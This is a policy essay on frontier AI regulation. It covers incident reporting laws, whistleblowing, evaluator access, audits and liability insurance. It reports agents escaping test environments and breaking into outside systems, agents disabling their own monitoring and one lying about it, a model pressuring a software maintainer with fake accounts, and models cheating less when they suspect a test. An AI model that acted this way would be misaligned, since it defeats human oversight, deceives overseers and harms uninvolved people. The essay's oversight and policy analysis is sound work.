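A cloud company may host models that hundreds of banks use, even if it trained none of them. To cover the company in that role, regulators would need a threshold based on how much other firms depend on it, rather than on compute, capability or research spending.

The EU and the UK already have special rules for suppliers whose failure could disrupt financial services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate technology suppliers as critical. They consider how a large failure would affect financial services, how important the dependent firms are, whether those firms use the supplier for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web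 Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies and make recommendations, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order a bank to suspend its use of a supplier. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee those services.

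Both tests apply whether the supplier sells storage or a language model, so an AI developer could qualify once enough banks relied on it, even if its models were far from the frontier. But both regimes cover only finance, and a hospital network or an electricity grid may depend on AI just as heavily.

Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models. Regulators could do this by extending dependence rules, which place duties on a few suppliers and on critical functions, to other critical sectors. Regulating every use of AI would be a much larger undertaking. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides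 who sees the advertisement.

### Models that slip through

Company-level rules work best for models that a developer uses only internally. Nobody outside the company depends on such a model or can test it without permission, but the developer might use it to trade in financial markets or to build its next model. A compute rule can cover the model if it applies from the start of training, as SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does. SB 53 requires a public report only when the developer makes the model available to others, but a large developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A developer with little revenue does not have this duty. The AI Act's duties mostly apply to models placed on the EU market, so they largely exclude purely internal use.

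Compute thresholds work less well for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, even if the model inherits much of the larger one's ability. If the large model's developer also makes the small one, company-level rules cover both. If an outsider makes it cheaply, only a capability test will catch it, and only if someone thinks to run one. New York's original text would have covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, and dropping that clause left a gap.

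The original developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may be covered at release, but users can then remove the model's safeguards or train it further. Under SB 53, the original training counts towards whether a modified model is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute. On that wording, someone who modifies a downloaded frontier model with little compute has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, so the developer duties do not apply to them. Rules based on dependence have a similar gap. If a hundred banks run the same downloaded model on their own machines, they are all exposed to its flaws, but there may be no supplier for a regulator to designate.

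## Incident reports and early warning

Regulators need to find out when something goes wrong, but the developer is often the first to see a failure and sometimes the only one, because frontier models run on machines controlled by their developers or a few cloud companies. An incident is an event that caused harm or seriously threatened to, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but didn't. Regulators can learn of either through public disclosures, mandatory incident reports, confidential near-miss reports or whistleblowers.

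### What each flow of information reveals

Suppose an AI agent under test finds an unguarded internet connection, leaves its test environment and starts guessing passwords on a hospital's server. An engineer notices and cuts it off before it gets in.

If the developer publishes an account, rival developers can check their own test environments for the same hole, and outside researchers can question the explanation. But the developer decides what to publish and when. Mandatory reporting takes that decision away, and a regulator that receives reports from several companies can notice a pattern none of them could see alone. However, it covers only incidents that meet the legal definition, and an incident in which the agent never got into the server would probably fall outside every definition discussed below.

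A confidential near-miss report would come from an engineer who knows who left the connection open and why. People seldom volunteer that information to the public or to an agency that can fine them. Near misses also happen often enough to reveal trends, which catastrophes do not. If catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ). That is still 5 percent when λ is 1, so three years without one barely rule out an average of one a year. Escapes from test environments are much more common, so counting them could show within months whether containment is improving.

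Whistleblowing is for cases where management is the problem, such as when it tells an engineer to delete logs. It can expose a false public statement or a missing report, which the other three flows do not reliably reveal. It is too rare and too dependent on one person's view to measure how often things go wrong.

### What the laws require

California's reporting duty took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

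- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

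The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists nearly the same four events for New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's core duties as substantially the same. The recipients and 72-hour limit below for Illinois come from Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, and the maximum fine comes from a second Particle News report.

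Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines these as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The safety chapter of the European code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest.

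| | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois (law in effect January 2027, core duties from 2028) | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $3 million per violation |
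| EU | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also require faster notice to the police or another suitable authority when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California and New York require this notice within 24 hours.

The American definitions leave out a great deal. SB 53 would not require a report if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, whereas the European code lists the theft of weights as a reportable breach. An agent that did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody would also fall below California's threshold for catastrophic risk, which does not count falls in share value.

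The first report can contain very little detail. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether internal use of a model was involved. A developer that later discovers the cause may file an amended report but does not have to. The European code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its end. New York could add follow-up requirements, since Wiley notes that the state's new office may write rules requiring information after an incident.

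Smaller frontier developers in California must report incidents but face no fine for failing to, because the legislature applied the penalty only to "large" developers. New York's penalty clause, as quoted by the insurance and risk publisher IRMI, has the same limit. Even a large developer may expect a failure to report to go unnoticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the statute supports its point.

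California and New York may each accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own reports. In that case, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report. California's SB 53 does not, so California might not learn of incidents at companies based there. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and audits.

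### Who may blow the whistle

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

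The weak point in California's AI whistleblower protections is that they cover too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A product engineer who discovers a danger by chance may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, such as a failure to file an incident report, but a serious danger may not involve any violation. It would be simple to protect anyone who works for a frontier developer, including contractors.

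Illinois created confidential channels and protections for employees, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists New York's act as one of the few frameworks without whistleblower protection. Gao (2026), in *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage* for the Chinese outlet Yicai, writes that the European Commission has opened a secure tool for people who work with AI providers and a complaints tool open to anyone.

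### From a report to a warning

A report prevents nothing until someone acts on it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a system for this in 2024, in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety*. It gives people three roles (finder, coordinator and defender) and borrows from the way computer-security researchers disclose software flaws. Applied to a model that can break into insulin pumps, it would work roughly like this:

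1. A finder, who may be a developer's test team, an outside evaluator or a user, discovers the ability and records what the model did and how reliably.
2. The finder tells the coordinator, a single government office with a secure channel. The coordinator checks the report, judges how urgent it is and works out who can reduce the danger.
3. The coordinator alerts those defenders, here the pump's manufacturer, the medical-device regulator and hospitals, and gives each only the detail it needs.
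4. The defenders patch the pumps or take them off the network, and tell the coordinator when they have finished. Wider publication can follow.

An early warning system gives defenders time to prepare before other developers, and eventually the makers of open-weight models, reach the same capability, or before the news leaks. It therefore has to warn them when a dangerous capability appears, before any harm occurs, whereas American reporting duties mostly apply after an injury.

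California has built about half of a system for incident reports and early warning. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services, hosts a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It may then pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. SB 53 doesn't require the office to warn anyone, and the list of recipients doesn't include private companies or foreign governments. A pump manufacturer, for example, would depend on an agency on the list to pass on a warning.

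*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that receives the incident reports. The report presents the law as a way out of a dilemma in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits for evidence may act too late. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The report concludes that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The definition of a reportable incident is the obvious place to start, because better sorting can't make up for incidents that are never reported.

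### Why NASA collects pilots' mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. In the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts may call back with questions. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the sender. NASA issues alerts about urgent hazards and puts other reports into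 a public database.

The FAA has agreed not to use these reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. To encourage reporting, its Advisory Circular 00-46 also provides that a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, though the finding of a violation still stands. This applies even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, but only if the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years.

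The FAA gives up only some penalties for honest mistakes, many of which it would never have heard about otherwise. In return, it learns about causes that only the people involved can explain. It keeps its full powers over crashes and deliberate violations.

None of the AI laws has an equivalent. California at least has developers report to an emergency office, while only the attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's office is part of a financial regulator and must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general. Neither statute provides leniency for developers that report promptly.

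Removing names from aviation incident reports protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. There are fewer than ten frontier AI developers, so a description of the test environment could identify the company and perhaps the team. The body that runs an AI reporting scheme would therefore have to keep individual reports confidential and publish only lessons drawn from several companies. It should also take reports directly from engineers, because they may fear their employer more than the state.

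### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", Gao reports.

The European duty comes closest to covering this incident. It had applied since August 2025, and if this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the code gave OpenAI five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. But testing a model may count as internal use, which the Act largely leaves out, and the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026, after the disclosure. Benifei's complaint also does not prove that OpenAI failed to report, because a confidential report to the AI Office might never reach a member of parliament.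 California law probably did not require a report. Nobody was injured, as far as is known, and a model leaving a test environment counts only if it deceived its developer in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal shows another gap in reporting rules. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the portal in June and that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Neither California's 15-day limit nor New York's 72-hour limit would have applied, because minor effects do not meet California's definition and New York's law was not yet in force. If they had applied, and OpenAI knew of the breach by the end of June, reports would have been due by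 mid-July in California and by 3 July in New York. The European code might have required a report, but the report would have gone to Brussels.

So even full compliance would have left the Australian government uninformed. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires a developer to tell a system's owner that the developer's model has broken in. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Requiring developers to notify the victim within, say, 72 hours would cost little, and it matters more here than a faster report to California's emergency office. Notification would still depend on when the developer finds out. New York's law handles this a little better than California's because its clock starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but under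 either law a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. No American incident law required public disclosure on this scale, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it. The cases cannot serve as a count of incidents, because OpenAI chose which to publish and often did so months after they happened. A rival that has published nothing does not necessarily have safer agents. Whether any of the 19 cases was reportable depends on its details, but in California misbehaviour without injury could qualify only under the clause on deception.

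Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October fit that clause much more closely. ABC News (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. If this was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report it. A lawyer could argue that the lie came after the monitoring was weakened and so did not help subvert it, or that the episode did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Regulators should hear about unexplained monitoring failures, and developers should not have to settle what a failure means before reporting it.

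The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was better than the final law. Its definition of a "safety incident" included an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Willkie, 2025). The final law cut the fines by 90% and adopted California's narrower list of incidents.

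California may now expand its incident reporting requirements. The state announced recommendations that include this change on 18 November, after what *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where the EU was affected, much of which a regulator with a working reporting system would already know.

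### Objections and design choices

A wider definition would bring in more reports, and critics of such duties worry that regulators would miss the important ones. The volume seems manageable with so few developers. If a broad rule produced 2,000 reports a year and a first reading took half an hour, reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one person's working year. Vague wording is a bigger problem, because how much a company reports will depend on how nervous its legal department is. The law could instead name observable events: a model enters an outside system without permission, someone copies weights without authorisation, or a model disables monitoring. Companies could report minor cases of the same kind in a monthly batch.

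The current secrecy is harder to defend. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies California shares with legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals from 2027, and New York's yearly reports start in 2028. If the office receives only three reports in a year, the public will learn almost nothing from an anonymised total. Publishing each incident after a fixed delay, once the defenders have acted, would serve the public better. A developer that wanted something withheld for longer could explain why, as SB 53 already requires when a company redacts its published safety documents.

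A company may also fear that its report will become evidence against it. Regulators could adapt the aviation bargain by treating a developer more leniently when it promptly reports a near miss, but not in cases of actual harm, concealment or repeated failure to fix the same fault. Legislators should be more careful with this than the FAA was, because a company might come to treat immunity as permission to take risks, whereas a pilot is in the aircraft and so has a strong reason not to repeat a mistake. It would be safer to give individual engineers broad protection and companies only a reduced fine.

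Some incident reports would be dangerous to share, such as one that explained how a model had helped to design a pathogen. Under SB 53, only staff who need to know may see the summaries of risk from internal use, but the law sets no such limit for incident reports. It only requires officials to "strongly consider" security and trade secrets before they pass a report on. A developer could leave the technical method out of its first notice and keep it on its own premises for cleared officials to inspect. The notice would say what kind of event occurred and who may be at risk, so officials could share the warning quickly without revealing the method.

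## Independent tests, audits and insurance

An incident report covers only what a developer noticed and chose to write down. To learn how dangerous a model is before anything goes wrong, a regulator needs someone other than the developer to examine it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They therefore want both regulators and third parties to oversee developers closely.

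Government testers, private auditors, licensed private regulators and insurers could all help assess whether AI developers are safe, but their incentives differ. An auditor may lose a client by correctly reporting that a developer is unsafe, while an insurer that misses the danger may have to pay for the damage.

### How much an evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The developer may also supply a version without refusal training, which shows roughly what a user could get by defeating the safeguards. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further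 on data the evaluator chooses). White-box access opens everything, including the activations (the numbers the model computes as it works), and lets the evaluator change them.

| Access | What it means if the evaluator finds a dangerous ability | What it means if the evaluator finds none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | The model has the ability | These prompts did not bring it out, but others might |
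| Fine-tuning | The model has the ability, or gains it with a little training | The ability is probably absent, if the evaluator trained the model competently |
| Full internals | As above, and the evaluator may be able to trace how it arises | The best evidence of absence available, though nobody can yet read a model's internals completely |

Testing a model only by querying it gives weak reassurance. If a model gave dangerous answers to 0.3 percent of queries, an evaluator who sent 1,000 queries would still see none 5 percent of the time, so a clean result cannot confidently rule out rates below 0.3 percent. A model that handles ten million queries a day could therefore pass the test and still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers a day. This estimate also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, but attackers look for the queries that work best. Some grey-box evaluators can see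 the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, so they can spot a one-in-a-million continuation that 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss.

Fine-tuning helps evaluators tell whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability or is just not using it. If a model fails a set of virology problems, the evaluator can train it briefly on similar ones with correct answers. A sharp improvement suggests the model already had most of the knowledge. Charnock and colleagues also cite work in which evaluators with white-box access found dangerous behaviour that queries had missed entirely.

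Evaluators need enough time as much as they need access. Under the European code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic gave the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

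The code also requires "appropriate" access but does not specify the level. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for the largest ones. Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model, and an evaluator's record of successful attacks would be useful to a criminal. A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and having evaluators work through a restricted connection or on site. Access that lets evaluators fine-tune the model seems a reasonable minimum whenever a release decision depends on the model lacking some ability.

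### Models that recognise a test

All of this evidence is weaker if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, covers a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

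That figure does not show how often suspicion of a test changes behaviour, because a model that considers the possibility may still reject it or behave the same way regardless. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's own assessment. Using tools that read the model's internals, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. It said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

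Another blogger, peralice (2026), did measure an effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was small and its result is tentative, since it covered one task and took a few days. Regulators need many more measurements of this kind.

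Asking a model whether it recognizes a test is not a reliable check. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations and disclosed its awareness more often.

A failed test is still informative, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test is unlikely to behave better unobserved, but a pass is weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would misbehave in real use. If the test catches nine in ten such models and never fails a good one, a pass reduces that chance to about 1 percent. If bad models usually recognise the test and it catches only two in ten, a pass reduces the chance only to about 8 percent.

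A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of capability less than tests of behaviour, because evaluators can use fine-tuning to recover an ability the model is hiding. For tests of behaviour, O'Brien recommends giving evaluators access to the model's internals, which can let them neutralise this awareness and observe how the model behaves without it. He also recommends stronger monitoring after release, which seems necessary if passing a test before release proves so little.

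### Government testers

The UK set up AISI, the best-known government tester, in 2023. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas that include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff can work with classified information, and taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies whose systems it tests.

AISI has little power, however. It tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, so a developer that disliked its findings could offer less time or access for the next model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AISI's trends report as data for decision makers, with no policy recommendations. A government tester that misses a danger loses credibility but no money. This gives it only a weak incentive to test more thoroughly, though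 that is probably better than a financial incentive to overlook dangers.

Testers can also cause incidents. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, models took unauthorised actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, and AISI published an incident report and tightened its security. California's reporting duty for developers would not have applied to a tester in AISI's position. Anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities should have the same containment and disclosure duties as its developer.

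### Private auditors

A private auditor can examine how a developer operates as well as its models, and so can find problems that a model test would miss, such as a company ignoring its own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, including evidence about its internal use of models, its protection against theft and how its managers make safety decisions.

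Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors still take much of what the company says on trust. Level 2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access and a broader look at the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to reach level 3 or 4 in practice. An audit can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

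The obvious weakness of audits is that the company usually chooses and pays its auditor. Accounting has long had this problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw accreditation. They would also make auditors disclose financial ties, require standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers.

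They recommend exploring other ways to pay auditors, and there is good evidence that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

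The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Repeating a smoke measurement is also easier than checking a judgement about a company's safety culture. Still, with fewer than ten companies involved, it would be simple to arrange a levy on developers and have a public body choose the auditors. Illinois already requires independent audits, so it would be a natural place to try this. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several contributors who work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, and who therefore have an interest in how large this market becomes.

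### Regulatory markets and the rating agencies

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would go further and let private organisations do the regulating. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme could regulate. Their proposal, which a law journal published in 2026, has four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments or a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
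2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government audits the regulators and holds them to the outcomes it has set.

In a regulatory market, elected governments would decide how much risk the public should bear, and competing private firms would work out how to enforce that decision. This division of labour is meant to solve two problems. Legislatures and agencies are too slow and lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies have the skill but were not elected to decide how much risk is acceptable. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continuously samples their transactions. A private regulator could also work in several countries at once, with a licence from each. Hadfield and Clark accept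 that regulatory markets will not suit every case.

Credit-rating agencies before 2008 worked in a similar way. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid an agency to rate them, and many investors could buy only securities with high ratings from an agency that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised. A bank therefore had to buy a rating but could choose which agency to buy it from. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83 percent of the mortgage securities given that rating that year were later downgraded.

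More competition might have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied corporate ratings as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Ratings from the two established agencies rose and became less accurate predictors of default. The agencies were competing for the companies that paid for ratings, which wanted high ones.

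Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would check results, whereas the SEC did not test whether ratings were accurate before it let investors rely on them. The proposal looks promising in fields where the government can count failures, such as fraudulent payments or car crashes, because it can then tell a good private regulator from a lax one within months.

Judging regulators by their clients' outcomes looks much less reliable for catastrophic risk, because catastrophes are too rare to count. Suppose a strict regulator keeps its clients' chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year, while a lax one lets it reach 1 percent. After five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one 95 percent, so a clean record barely distinguishes them. Mortgage securities also looked safe while house prices rose. Meanwhile, the lax regulator can charge its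 clients less and demand less of them.

The government could instead set targets for something it can measure. AISI's testers, for instance, record how long they need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Such targets would help, although developers might learn to meet them without reducing the danger. Private regulators would also have very few customers. A regulator with two frontier developers as clients might lose half its income by offending one, so the government would need to assign clients to regulators. The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law ordered only a study.

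### When the harm is larger than the company

Insurers have a stronger reason to judge risk well, since they lose money when they are wrong. But companies buy insurance only against losses they would have to bear, and in a catastrophe those may be a small part of the harm.

Take a company with $100 billion of assets that runs a 0.1 percent risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

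0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year.

The company can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is

0.001 × $100 billion = $0.1 billion a year.

The company bears 1 percent of the risk it creates. Suppose a safety measure would cost $1 billion a year and halve the risk. The measure would save the public $5 billion in expected harm but save the company only $50 million in expected payments. A company that cared only about profit would reject the measure, even if every court worked perfectly.

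One remedy is to require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a frontier model. They would then pay for some of the risk upfront through their premiums, and insurers could inspect them and charge careful developers less. But insurers may be unable to cover large enough losses. For the $1 billion measure to pay for itself, the company and its insurers would together have to be liable for at least $2 trillion. The broker Aon put the total capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024. An insurer that covers at most $50 billion also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $50 billion or $10 trillion.

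Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed making AI companies pay before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the harm the catastrophe could have caused. In the example, the company escapes liability for $9.9 billion of expected harm a year. If such accidents had a 20 percent chance of happening each year, extra damages of $49.5 billion per accident would make up the difference, and the company could pay them. If the chance were 2 percent, the extra damages would have to be $495 billion, which the company could not pay. Weil's remedy therefore works best for risks that frequently cause smaller accidents first.

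The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for actual harm, which would make awards on this scale hard to defend. Only someone who has suffered a loss can sue, so penalizing a near miss that hurt nobody would require a new law. Huge penalties would also discourage developers from reporting near misses.

### Pooled cover

The third remedy is to make the industry share the cost. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With some 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total about $16 billion. Above that, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides what to do.

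The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million. A worse accident could exhaust the pool. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima disaster at about 12 trillion yen, then roughly $100 billion.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Cristian Trout (2024), argues for a version of this system in which frontier developers would be liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout, who now works at an AI insurance company, sees insurance as a complement to regulation and expects insurers to model risks and press for stricter rules.

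A pool of eight developers that each owed up to $20 billion would provide at most $160 billion, or 1.6 percent of the harm in the example. That would do little for the victims, but it would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety, and developers understand frontier models better than any insurer does. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A limit on liability weakens the incentive for safety because it frees developers from paying for the worst cases. A legislature that copied Price-Anderson would do better to set high contributions and leave out the limit.

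### What insurers have been willing to cover

Insurers have grown cautious about AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject such requests quickly, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

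Other insurers have begun to cover AI losses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for losses from chatbots that perform badly, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The AI Underwriting Company launched the same year to combine insurance for AI agents with standards and audits. Insurers can price losses like these because one customer's faulty chatbot usually has little to do with another's. They worry much more about a single faulty model producing thousands of claims at once, the common-cause failure that also worries financial supervisors.

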